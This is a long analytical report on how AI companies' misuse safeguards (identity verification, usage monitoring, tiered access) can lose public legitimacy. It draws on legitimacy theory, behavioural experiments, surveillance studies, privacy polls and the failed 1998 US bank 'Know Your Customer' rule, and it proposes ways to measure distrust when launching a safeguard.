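# When AI misuse safeguards look like social control, and how to design them to keep public legitimacy

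## AI misuse safeguards and what it means for them to lose legitimacy

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI system to cause serious harm, such as a shooting planned in conversation with a chatbot or an attack on a power company's computers. The companies behind the best-known systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), rely on three kinds of safeguard. They check who users are, inspect what users do, and limit what particular users can get from a model.

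The same measures let a company, and at times a government, see what people ask in private and decide what answers they get. Some people therefore see them as tools of social control, used to manage what a population says or does in ways that go beyond the safeguard's stated purpose. Anyone who designs or judges a safeguard needs a way to tell whether that suspicion is right, partly right or wrong.

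### Three kinds of safeguard

Identity verification means checking who a user is, usually with an official document and a live photo. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, some users must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks for this in "a few use cases" and says it does so to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and obey the law. A contractor, Persona Identities, holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, and will disclose data when a valid legal process requires it.

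An identity check ties an account to a person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new email address and lets the company offer riskier functions to people it has vetted. It does not stop an attack by itself. Banks follow a stricter version called know your customer (KYC), which requires them to identify customers and understand their normal activity. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that AI providers run or could run, notes that the providers' account checks fall short of full KYC.

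Usage monitoring is the inspection of what users do with a service, by software or by people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this. Software scans content and account behaviour for possible violations. Trained staff then read whatever it flags, along with the surrounding conversation, because the software can miss intent. They may dismiss the case, ban the user (who can appeal) or pass it on for deeper investigation. When they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company tells the police. A proactive referral is a company's report of a private conversation to the authorities without being asked.

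Monitoring also requires keeping records. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its developer platform for 30 days by default, and that Google's standard period on Vertex AI, its business service, is 90 days.

Access restriction is a limit on who may use a model or on what it will do for them. In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access for computer-security work, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with one published software flaw. The ordinary model refused to write a program that exploits the flaw. The same model wrote the program for a vetted defender but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI opened to a small group under stronger checks, built the live attack and broke into a test service. Defenders and attackers want the same program, so a refusal that stops attackers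 also obstructs defenders, and OpenAI therefore makes the limit depend on who is asking. This combines all three safeguards, because the company verifies the defender, relaxes the model's refusals and keeps watching for misuse.

### Who imposes them

Companies adopted most of the measures described so far themselves, but states can also impose safeguards by law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments extend know-your-customer (KYC) checks to buyers of the computing power used to train large models.

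Responsibility is harder to place when a company acts under a state's order. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The bar covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. A company can only enforce a nationality rule if it knows its users' nationality, so the restriction created a reason for more identity checks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guidance note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

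Two weeks later, the government approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. On the same day, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026), OpenAI said it was restricting its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Customers without access could not easily tell how free OpenAI had been to decline the request.

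### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to set a rule and deserves compliance, whether or not that right is justified. The public might therefore accept an intrusive check from a company with good publicists and reject a modest, careful one.

The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006) writes in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* that people who see an authority as "appropriate, proper, and just" feel that they ought to defer to it and do so voluntarily. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, reviewed the research on police and found that perceived legitimacy influences compliance and cooperation at least as much as fear of punishment does. They write that threats also work, but that the effect is usually small and depends on a high chance of getting caught, which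 requires constant, expensive surveillance. They trace legitimacy to procedural justice, or fairness in how an authority makes decisions, which means that people get a say, the decision-maker is neutral and people are treated with respect.

These findings concern police forces, which people can't opt out of the way they can cancel a subscription to an AI service. The findings probably apply best to ordinary users, whose patience and reports of abuse an AI company needs. Someone intent on mass murder is unlikely to defer to safeguards voluntarily.

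People can also accept the same rule for different reasons. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) separates three types of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its belief that an arrangement is right, and cognitive legitimacy on the arrangement making sense and nobody thinking to question it. A security researcher may accept an identity check because it unlocks a better tool, while another user may accept it because they think strangers should not get help with weapons. Someone who shows a passport to open a bank account may not think about it at all, but AI companies cannot yet count on that kind of acceptance. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) calls an organisation "accepted" when nobody has recently examined it, "proper" when it has passed an examination, and "debated" when people actively disagree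 about it, as they do about AI safeguards.

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled justify those rules, and the ruled show their consent through some recognised act, such as voting or entering a contract. He thinks it a mistake to define legitimacy by whether people believe power is legitimate. His example is the British electoral system, whose results had drifted away from the votes people cast. Because British society believes in representation, the system was losing legitimacy even before the public noticed the problem. Similarly, a company that promised to use passport scans only for identity checks would lose legitimacy as soon as it used them for something else, even if nobody complained. Beetham's account is especially useful to designers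 because they can check a safeguard against his conditions before anyone protests.

The June 2026 order shows that a safeguard can meet one condition for legitimacy without clearly meeting another. Anthropic treated the order as legally binding and obeyed it. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and said that a power to block unsafe models belongs in a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and technically grounded. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but its complaint concerns the order's justification, which legality alone does not supply.

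Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance does not give a system the right to govern. On this view, when a company writes its own rules, appeals and published principles can make its decisions fairer, but they do not justify the company holding that power in the first place. Abiri wrongly credits Beetham with the belief-based definition of legitimacy, which Beetham's book attacks, but the error does not undermine the argument about private power.

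### Four reactions that people run together

Someone can dislike a safeguard simply because it gets in the way. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged many users' complaints that Fable's protections were too broad. A programmer who gives up on a blocked question about network security may still think well of the company.

Distrust is a judgement that the institution is, say, careless or insincere. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) gives an example from interviews with users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. The interviewees suspected that companies tuned their guardrails more for appearances or legal liability than for users' wellbeing. They did not describe a plot, and their views on age checks were conditional rather than simply hostile.

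Warranted suspicion is a belief, based on adequate evidence, that an institution is abusing a safeguard or is likely to. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed, in the middle of a long post, that it "may refer" imminent threats against other people to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected the reactions, including predictions that the surveillance would expand under public, corporate and government pressure, as it had elsewhere in the technology industry. By April 2026 OpenAI was writing "we notify law enforcement" and describing its criteria as flexible enough to cover a user who never mentions a target, a method or a time. This change gives the critics' prediction some support, but it does not show abuse, since the stated purpose was still to prevent violence.

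A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret and harmful plan, without adequate evidence for it. Al-Sibai quotes a blogger who recalled the documents on US surveillance that the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, and who wrote that it was "not paranoid" to think ChatGPT was now forwarding interesting content to the government. The leak makes it reasonable to ask whether this is happening, but it is not evidence about what OpenAI does. Someone who asserts on the strength of the leak alone that the forwarding is happening, as part of a hidden plan, holds a conspiracy theory. New evidence can change whether a belief counts as one. Someone who asserted on a hunch in 2012 what Snowden's documents showed a year later held a conspiracy theory until the documents made the belief well founded.

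One person can have all four reactions, but each calls for a different response. A quicker form will annoy fewer people, but it won't reassure a user who thinks the company is insincere. If a company dismisses a justified suspicion as a conspiracy theory, it gives its critics another reason to complain.

### What a loss of legitimacy costs, and how to see it

A safeguard loses legitimacy when it causes a loss of trust, cooperation, users or political support. This loss can take at least five forms, each with observable signs.

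| Cost | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave | Cancellations and falling use among people who met the safeguard, compared with similar people who did not | A rival's new model may have drawn them away, and some of those leaving are the intended targets |
| Users evade | Borrowed or bought accounts, forged documents, moves to models outside the company's control | Successful evaders leave few traces, so the counts run low |
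| People stop cooperating | Abandoned checks, fewer reports of abuse, survey answers about topics people now avoid | Fewer reports can also mean less abuse |
| A policy is reversed | Withdrawals, court rulings and new laws, with the reasons that officials or companies gave | The reversal may correct a technical error and have little to do with public trust |
| False beliefs spread | Repeated surveys with factual questions whose answers are known | Counts of angry posts measure noise, and a few people can make a lot of it |

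Companies sometimes admit to these costs without quantifying them. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable so that it could study attempts to get around the model's protections, and said the change "carries real costs for us with customers". It did not say whether those costs were lost contracts or only complaints. Abiri gives the example of social media platforms, whose crisis of legitimacy put them at real risk of losing their audience and facing tighter regulation, though a risk is weaker evidence than a measured loss.

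Evasion can undo a safeguard. Users can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Ansari notes that controls on a provider's platform are ineffective there. When a user switches, the company loses revenue and can no longer see what the user is doing. This matters little for safety if the user was harmless, but if the user was dangerous, the safeguard has moved the danger elsewhere without reducing it.

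Lost cooperation is harder to detect because logs don't record the questions people decide not to ask. Al-Sibai reports that after OpenAI's 2025 disclosure, Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, warned that the lack of confidentiality could be a problem for criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. If those lawyers stop using the service for such work, the company will see only a slight fall in traffic.

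Reversals are hard to interpret, even though they are easy to date. For example, the US government partly relaxed its June order within two weeks, after Anthropic objected publicly, but this sequence does not show that a loss of legitimacy caused the change.

### The cost of failing to act

A company can also lose legitimacy by doing too little. Deephouse and colleagues draw on an older distinction between two challenges to an organisation. In a performance challenge, people share the organisation's purpose but think it has failed to deliver, as when a company reads conversations and still misses a killer. In a value challenge, they object to the purpose itself. A company that reads conversations competently may still face this challenge from people who think nobody should read them.

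OpenAI was accused of surveillance after its 2025 disclosure. After the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, it was accused of having banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, recognized these opposing pressures early. In a comment that Al-Sibai quotes, Cohn called the police referrals an "entirely predictable course correction" after lawsuits and a press campaign had blamed OpenAI for what unwell users did.

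The two losses also appear differently in a company's figures. A safeguard that annoys people drives away a few users every week, which an analyst can chart. The harm from a missing safeguard may stay at zero for years and then occur in a single day, so an assessment that covers only a quiet period will underestimate the risk of doing nothing.

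## Finding out whether a safeguard will cause distrust

By the time users cancel their accounts or post angry complaints, a company has already lost legitimacy. A designer can use experiments on how people react to control, and surveys about rules that do not exist yet, to forecast that loss. Most of this research is not about AI, so its value depends on how closely the situation in each study resembles an identity check or a scan of private messages.

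### Control can reduce what people volunteer

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether control puts off people who would have cooperated anyway. They paired participants as a "principal", who stood for an employer, and an "agent", who stood for a worker. The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give the principal, who received two points for each one given. A purely selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice open or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

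Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free. But the minimum also stopped selfish agents from giving nothing, so its overall effect depended on how high it was. A low minimum gained little from the selfish agents and lost a good deal from the generous ones, while a high minimum came closer to making up for its losses. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

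The effect has been replicated in a weaker form. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but these were usually smaller than the principal's gain from the minimum. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

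Some safeguards resemble the low minimum. If an attacker can pass an identity check with a borrowed passport, the check does little to stop the people it is aimed at, yet every honest user still has to go through it. But the principal in the game imposed control for personal gain, whereas a misuse safeguard protects strangers. A user who approves of that purpose may not take the check as an insult.

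### Voluntary and enforced versions of the same rule

*Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in spring 2020 about five measures: a contact-tracing app, vaccination, masks, limits on contacts and limits on travel. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed to follow each measure themselves, once assuming the government strongly recommended it and once assuming the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

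The tracing app is the closest of the five to an AI safeguard, because it used personal data to protect other people. A voluntary app got one of the top two ratings from 51% of respondents, but a compulsory app got one from only 29%. The share who gave the lowest rating rose from 22% to 41%. For masks and travel limits, compulsion made no difference on average, because support rose among about as many people as it fell. Schmelz suggests that the intrusion on privacy may explain why people objected more to compulsion for the app and for vaccination, though the measures differ in other ways too.

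People who distrusted the government objected more to compulsion on all five measures, though the link was modest. For contacts, travel and masks, one standard deviation more distrust went with 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations more aversion to compulsion. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) People who thought that most others can be trusted also objected more. Schmelz explains that such people expect their community to cooperate without force, and may take enforcement as a sign that the government doesn't expect this. If AI users are similar, some of a company's most public-spirited customers will resent a compulsory check.

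The same people rated both versions, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap. But respondents who see two versions side by side may exaggerate the contrast, and nobody in the survey faced a real compulsory app. The link with trust is a correlation, since Schmelz did not experimentally change anyone's trust. The answers about the voluntary app did match later behaviour. 36% of respondents fully agreed to use it, and six weeks after its launch people had installed it on about 37% of the phones that could run it. Germany launched the app as a voluntary measure, so the answers about compulsion were not compared with actual behaviour.

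A single survey also can't show whether opposition lasts. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) followed 2,018 Germans through three surveys between April 2020 and May 2021. At any one time, about 17% of Germans opposed voluntary vaccination for themselves, but only 3.3% of the people followed opposed it every time. For compulsory vaccination, the figures were 33% and 16.5%. Three-quarters of the consistent opponents of compulsory vaccination were willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. Schmelz and Bowles infer that an early mandate could have hardened opposition that was still temporary.

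Beliefs distinguished these consistent opponents of compulsory vaccination from other people much better than personal background did. Characteristics such as gender and education explained 3% of the difference between the two groups. When Schmelz and Bowles added beliefs and attitudes, including trust in public institutions and belief that the vaccine worked, the figure rose to 48%. People who had opposed voluntary vaccination were 12 percentage points more likely to come to favour it for each standard deviation by which their belief that the vaccine worked rose. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that an AI company could test whether users object less to a safeguard after seeing evidence that it stops attacks.

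### Secret surveillance and later trust

The best evidence on the effects of real surveillance over decades comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, relied on unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s, informers made up about 1% of the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimated how this surveillance affected trust after the regime fell.

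The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already disaffected, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties could mislead. The three economists therefore compared counties on either side of district borders. Each Stasi district office ran its own surveillance strategy, so the density of informers could change sharply at a border, while most other policy came from the central government and was the same on both sides. The economists also predicted each county's informer density from the density in the rest of its district and used only that prediction, which removed the influence of anything peculiar to the county itself.

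Lichter and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density, which is more than a third of the average density, reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. It also reduced political participation and lowered monthly income by €84. In the version published in a journal (2021), they again concluded that denser spying left people with persistently lower trust in each other and in institutions.

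An effect of that size is small for any one person, but it outlasted the organisation that caused it. It would be a mistake to apply the number to AI monitoring, because the informers worked in secret for a dictatorship and betrayed people who knew them personally. A company that announces its scans and looks only for planned violence is very different. The comparison becomes more relevant if a company reports conversations to the police without having clearly told users that it does so, because users then learn that what they said in confidence was passed on.

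Schmelz found that people who grew up in East Germany, especially older people, objected less to most compulsory Covid measures than West Germans did. This is compatible with the result from Lichter and colleagues, because they compared places within East Germany. People can get used to control and still trust each other less, so a company that judges its monitoring by the number of complaints could miss a real loss of trust.

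### From distrust to belief in conspiracies

None of these studies measured belief in conspiracy theories. One common explanation for such beliefs is that people who feel they lack control look for patterns, and a hidden plot provides one. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments supporting this idea. In one, participants who had recalled a situation in which they lacked control were more likely to see a conspiracy in an ambiguous story than those who had recalled being in control. If this is right, any safeguard that takes choices away from people could encourage conspiracy theories, even if the company runs it honestly.

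Later research has given the idea little support. Van Elk and Lodder (2018) found no such effect in a series of similar experiments, reported in *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control Do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception*. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) pooled the available studies in *Does Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Beliefs?* and found little evidence overall that threatening people's sense of control makes them believe in conspiracies.

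These experiments mostly used brief exercises, such as writing about a bad memory. Losing a paid account because of a failed face scan is more serious and might have a stronger effect. But a designer who assumes that a strict safeguard will breed conspiracy theories is relying on a finding that researchers have mostly failed to replicate.

Long-term trends do not support the assumption either. In *Have Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Increased over Time?*, Uscinski and colleagues (2022) tracked how many Americans believed each of 46 conspiracy theories, in some cases over half a century. They also tracked belief in six theories in six European countries, and Americans' general tendency to see conspiracies between 2012 and 2021. They found no systematic increase on any of these measures, even though the 2012 to 2021 period includes the Snowden disclosures and a great expansion in the data companies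 hold about people. A flat average could still hide the growth of one theory within one group, such as users a company has banned, so a company would need to ask about the specific beliefs its own safeguard might cause.

It would also need to avoid counting every suspicion as a conspiracy theory, because people can worry that surveillance powers could be misused without believing in a secret plan. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June poll of 1,003 adult US citizens, found that 72% were very or somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers to target political opponents or suppress dissent.

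### An experiment with ChatGPT users

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, ran an experiment closer to the decisions an AI company makes. They showed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the participant's conversations. A scenario might involve a hospital in the European Union that received anonymised conversations about health to train AI models. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the scenario, including who received the data, why, and whether the user had agreed. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

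The table shows how some of the changes moved the average ratings on a 100-point scale. For recipients, the comparison is with a hospital.

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told about the collection, instead of asked beforehand | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told about the collection, but not asked | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
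| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Recipient is a big technology company | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Recipient is a government agency | −0.2 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care about consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details, and that they apply the same expectations whoever receives the data. But their figures suggest that participants in this experiment cared more about being told of the collection than about being asked for consent. They objected when nobody told them, but rated being told almost the same as being asked.

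The protections also had small effects. Even when the scenario included consent, anonymised conversations and the removal of personal details, participants rated the appropriateness of the sharing at only about 41 on average, below the neutral midpoint of 50. Dropping all three protections lowered the rating by less than eight points. A company could follow good procedure in every respect and still find that most users dislike the sharing.

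The finding that the recipient made no difference is surprising, and a company should be slow to rely on it. The data make a large average effect unlikely in this set-up, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a government agency and a hospital runs from roughly −2.4 to +1.9 points. However, the set-up may not reflect how people react in real life.

One problem is that participants may have skimmed the scenarios. The median participant finished the whole survey in 17.5 minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds per scenario, even with no time spent on the other questions. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario. This noticeably lengthened the survey, which suggests that some participants had been spending less than that. The researchers dropped the requirement. People who skim are likely to miss details, which would shrink the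 effect of every feature.

The averages could also hide opposite reactions, because participants who trusted a government agency more than a hospital would cancel out those who trusted it less. The recipients were also generic, and "a government agency" may not provoke the reaction that a named immigration or police agency would. The results for location have a separate problem, because the published table repeats the appropriateness figures for two of the recipients in the rows for China and the European Union.

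The experiment also did not test a safeguard directly. Tran and colleagues measured reactions to data sharing. They did not vary an identity check or an alert about planned violence, or ask how each scenario changed trust in the company or belief in a conspiracy. Because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, it excluded people who had already stopped using it over privacy.

The survey answers also call for caution because stated concern does not reliably predict that people will leave a service or stop confiding in it. Of the participants, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

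### What the 2026 polls asked

Polls cover many more people than the experiment did, but small differences in their questions make the results hard to compare. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February about chatbots and the effects of AI. That same month, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime* (2023) asked 2,000 US adults about something close to proactive referral.

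The think tank ITIF published the February survey as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), while the pollster's memo was titled *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). The data support both headlines, but each would give someone who saw only that one a different idea of what the public cares about most.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
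|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2026 | Whether technology companies' "greater obligation" is to "protect their consumers' data privacy" or to cooperate with the government against terrorism and crime | 62% protect privacy, 20% cooperate, 18% not sure |
| YouGov, June 2026 | Whether people would "sacrifice more personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism" | 34% would, 38% would not, 28% not sure |
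| Morning Consult, February 2026 | Whether using AI to monitor Americans "without a court-issued warrant" violates the Fourth Amendment (the memo's summary, since it does not print the question) | 70% agree |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Whether "the increased use of AI" will make people's personal information more or less secure | 71% less, 3% more, 10% not much difference, 16% not sure |
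| Verasight, September 2023 | Whether online services "should monitor people's online behavior, and report crime to law enforcement" | 51% agree, 49% disagree |

YouGov put both questions to the same people in the same week, but support for the security side was 20% on one and 34% on the other. Under the wording of the second question, people had to assume that giving up privacy works. The first question didn't include that assumption, and it also framed the choice as one between customers and the government. A company could get a high approval figure for its monitoring by building success into the question, but users will judge the real safeguard without being assured that it works.

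Verasight's poll appears to show much more support for monitoring than YouGov's. Verasight asked people to agree or disagree with a statement in favour of monitoring, and reported no "not sure" answers. YouGov asked people to choose between two competing duties and let them say they were unsure. The polls were also nearly three years apart and used different panels, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

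The question about warrants mentions the missing court order and a constitutional right, both of which encourage people to object. It also covers monitoring in general, while the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and usually does not apply to a private company that scans its own service. The 70% figure is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's scans, and more relevant to government requests for the results. Morning Consult ran the poll on a single day during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about the dispute.

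People's answers also depend on which agency is named, at least when they can compare several. When YouGov asked how often technology companies should share customers' data with particular agencies that request it, 16% answered "never" for the FBI and 31% did for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A company that asks its users only about sharing with "the authorities" could get a reassuring answer that does not hold for the agency it ends up dealing with.

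Conditions make an even larger difference. Only 6% of YouGov's respondents thought it always acceptable for the government to monitor a citizen's private social media messages, and 29% thought it never acceptable. A majority (55%) would accept it only if the person is under investigation for a crime. Most respondents (79%) also favoured requiring online platforms to notify users when government agencies request their data, and 9% opposed it.

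Opinions about the institutions behind a safeguard can change even when the safeguard doesn't. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats and Democratic leaners with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, while the share among Republicans and Republican leaners fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. A company that introduced a government-backed check in those two years and surveyed mostly Democrats could easily have blamed the check for a loss of confidence that had other causes.

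### A plan for measuring the effect

A company can avoid that mistake by building a comparison into the launch. Suppose it plans to require an identity document from anyone who wants to use a model to write working attack code. It should survey users before it announces the requirement, because news coverage may change their opinions long before the check takes effect. The survey should include people who will face the check and people who will not, and the company should be able to contact the same people again.

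It can then stagger the launch by randomly assigning accounts to groups that get the check starting in, for instance, weeks one, five and nine. Until week nine, the last group shows what would have happened without the check. If average trust falls from 60 to 52 among people who have had the check, and from 60 to 57 among people who haven't, the check accounts for five of the eight points. The other three come from something that affected everyone.

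The company has to compare the groups as it originally assigned them, including people who abandoned the check or closed their accounts. Otherwise the most offended users will disappear from the data, and the check will look better than it is.

A staggered launch measures the effect of encountering the check, but not the effect of knowing that it exists, since people in the waiting group read the same news. To estimate the second effect, the company needs an outside comparison group, such as users of a similar service that has no check. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of users will differ in other ways, but it is better than attributing every change after the announcement to the safeguard.

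The survey should ask separately about burden, trust and belief in hidden purposes.

| What to measure | Example question | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | How easy or difficult was it to complete the check? | If only this gets worse, the company can look for a simpler process |
| Trust | How much do you trust the company to use your document only for the purposes it has stated? | A fall here with no rise in burden means that a simpler form is unlikely to help |
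| Belief in hidden purposes | Which of these things, if any, does the company use your document for? (a list of real and invented uses, with "not sure" as an option) | More people choosing an invented use points to a false belief, and more choosing a real but unannounced use points to a failure of disclosure |

The last question is useful only if someone has established what the company really does with the documents. An outside auditor is better placed to do this than the team that designed the check. The survey should also separate beliefs about present uses from predictions about future ones, such as a government demanding the documents.

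The company can measure how much its wording affects the answers by randomly splitting the sample in half and showing each half a different version. One half might read that the company will share data with "law enforcement", and the other that it will share data with a specific, named agency. The company can also have an independent pollster ask a separate random sample the same questions, since some users may hesitate to tell a company that they distrust it.

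Small effects require large samples. A company needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the size that Lichter and colleagues found, and about 400 for a difference of 0.2. It needs about 1,800 in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 13% in the share who believe the safeguard has a particular hidden purpose. A large AI service can easily recruit that many people, but a company running a specialised programme for a few hundred security researchers can't, and would do better to interview them.

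Delaying a safeguard for some users also leaves a gap in protection. In the example above, the last group would have eight weeks in which they could use the model to write attack code without showing a document. If that is too dangerous, the company can impose the check on everyone at once and vary only the explanation, such as by telling some users how well the check has worked elsewhere. It should not hide monitoring from one group to measure the effect of disclosure, because users who found out would have good reason to distrust the company.

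Opposition can be temporary, so a single survey can mislead. In Schmelz and Bowles's data, about five times as many people opposed voluntary vaccination at any one time as opposed it throughout. The company should therefore repeat the survey after a few months and again after a year. It should also track behaviour, such as how many people complete the check, keep using the service and report abuse, since many of Tran and colleagues' participants confided in a service whose privacy they doubted.

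The company can also use the same groups to help find out whether the check reduces misuse. Serious attacks are probably too rare to show up in a comparison over a few weeks, so the company will have to look at more frequent events, such as banned users returning under new accounts or misuse attempts that its staff have confirmed.

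## Learning from customer checks in banking

Banks have checked identities and monitored accounts for decades, long enough to reveal problems that a year of surveys would miss. In the United States, public protest stopped a broad set of checks in 1999, but a narrower set became law in 2003 with few objections from customers.

### The rule that failed

In December 1998, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision proposed nearly identical "Know Your Customer" rules for banks. The Federal Reserve (1998) version would have required a bank to establish who its customers were and where their money came from. The bank would then have had to work out which transactions were normal for each customer, watch for departures from that pattern, and report suspicious ones to the government.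 It would have had to turn away prospective customers who refused to answer its questions.

Banks were already doing much of this. They had been required to report suspicious transactions since April 1996. *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act* (Nojeim, 1999), testimony for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cited a survey in which 86% of responding banks had know-your-customer programmes or policies by 1990. The regulators wanted to formalise these practices. The Federal Reserve expected legitimate customers to answer more willingly once they knew that the law required every bank to ask.

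The public reacted very differently. The FDIC received 254,394 comments, of which 105 supported the rule, according to its withdrawal notice, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). The previous record for a proposed banking rule was under 3,500 comments (Jordon, *Bank Rule Plan Raises Privacy Flag*, 1999).

Most of the comments came through one campaign, run by the Libertarian Party. The party took credit for 171,268 of them, about two-thirds of the total, in its press release *Know Your Customer regulation is wounded -- but is it dead?* (1999). Its website, DefendYourPrivacy.com, had opened less than three weeks before the deadline and let visitors send an objection to the FDIC and alert their friends. The party also collected names and addresses, which its spokesman called "a valuable list" in American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From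 Failed Laundering Rule*.

But opposition extended well beyond libertarians. Jordon reported that the religious broadcaster Pat Robertson gave out the FDIC's telephone number on television and that radio talk shows joined the opposition. The ACLU (1999) named the conservative Eagle Forum and the consumer group Consumers Union among the critics. The FDIC had also asked for comments online, which was still unusual. Gellman (1999), in *@INFO.POLICY*, pointed out that email let people send a ready-made objection with a few clicks, so comparing the number of comments with those on earlier rules overstates how much angrier people were about this one.

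The comments don't measure what share of Americans opposed the rule, because only people who cared enough to write were counted. Still, if the party's figure is right, about 83,000 comments came from elsewhere, more than 20 times the previous record. Some of those were also form letters, which make it easier to object, but people still have to agree with the objection enough to send it.

### Which objections were right

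Critics of the proposed "Know Your Customer" rules were right that banks would have monitored people whom nobody suspected of anything. The Federal Reserve wrote that banks would need to develop "customer profiles". Critics were also right that the government would receive the results without a warrant. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001) explains that this was legal because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment gives customers no expectation of privacy in their bank's records.

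Other claims were exaggerated. Orlando Weekly's *Spies in your bank account* told readers that banks would report anyone whose deposits and withdrawals departed from their usual pattern, and that the FBI might then visit. But the Federal Reserve had written that banks should not report every unexpected transaction. Banks could also set limits for a whole class of accounts and look only at transactions that exceeded them.

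The FDIC's rebuttal was also misleading. Sciacca (1999), in *Proposed Regulation on "Know Your Customer"*, told Congress that the agencies had never intended banks to monitor "every transaction, every customer and every account". That was fair for ordinary accounts, but the proposal did require an ongoing monitoring system, and the Federal Reserve thought banks might need to review most or all transactions in some categories, such as those of wealthy private-banking clients. People who read the proposal after hearing the FDIC's reassurance could have become more suspicious.

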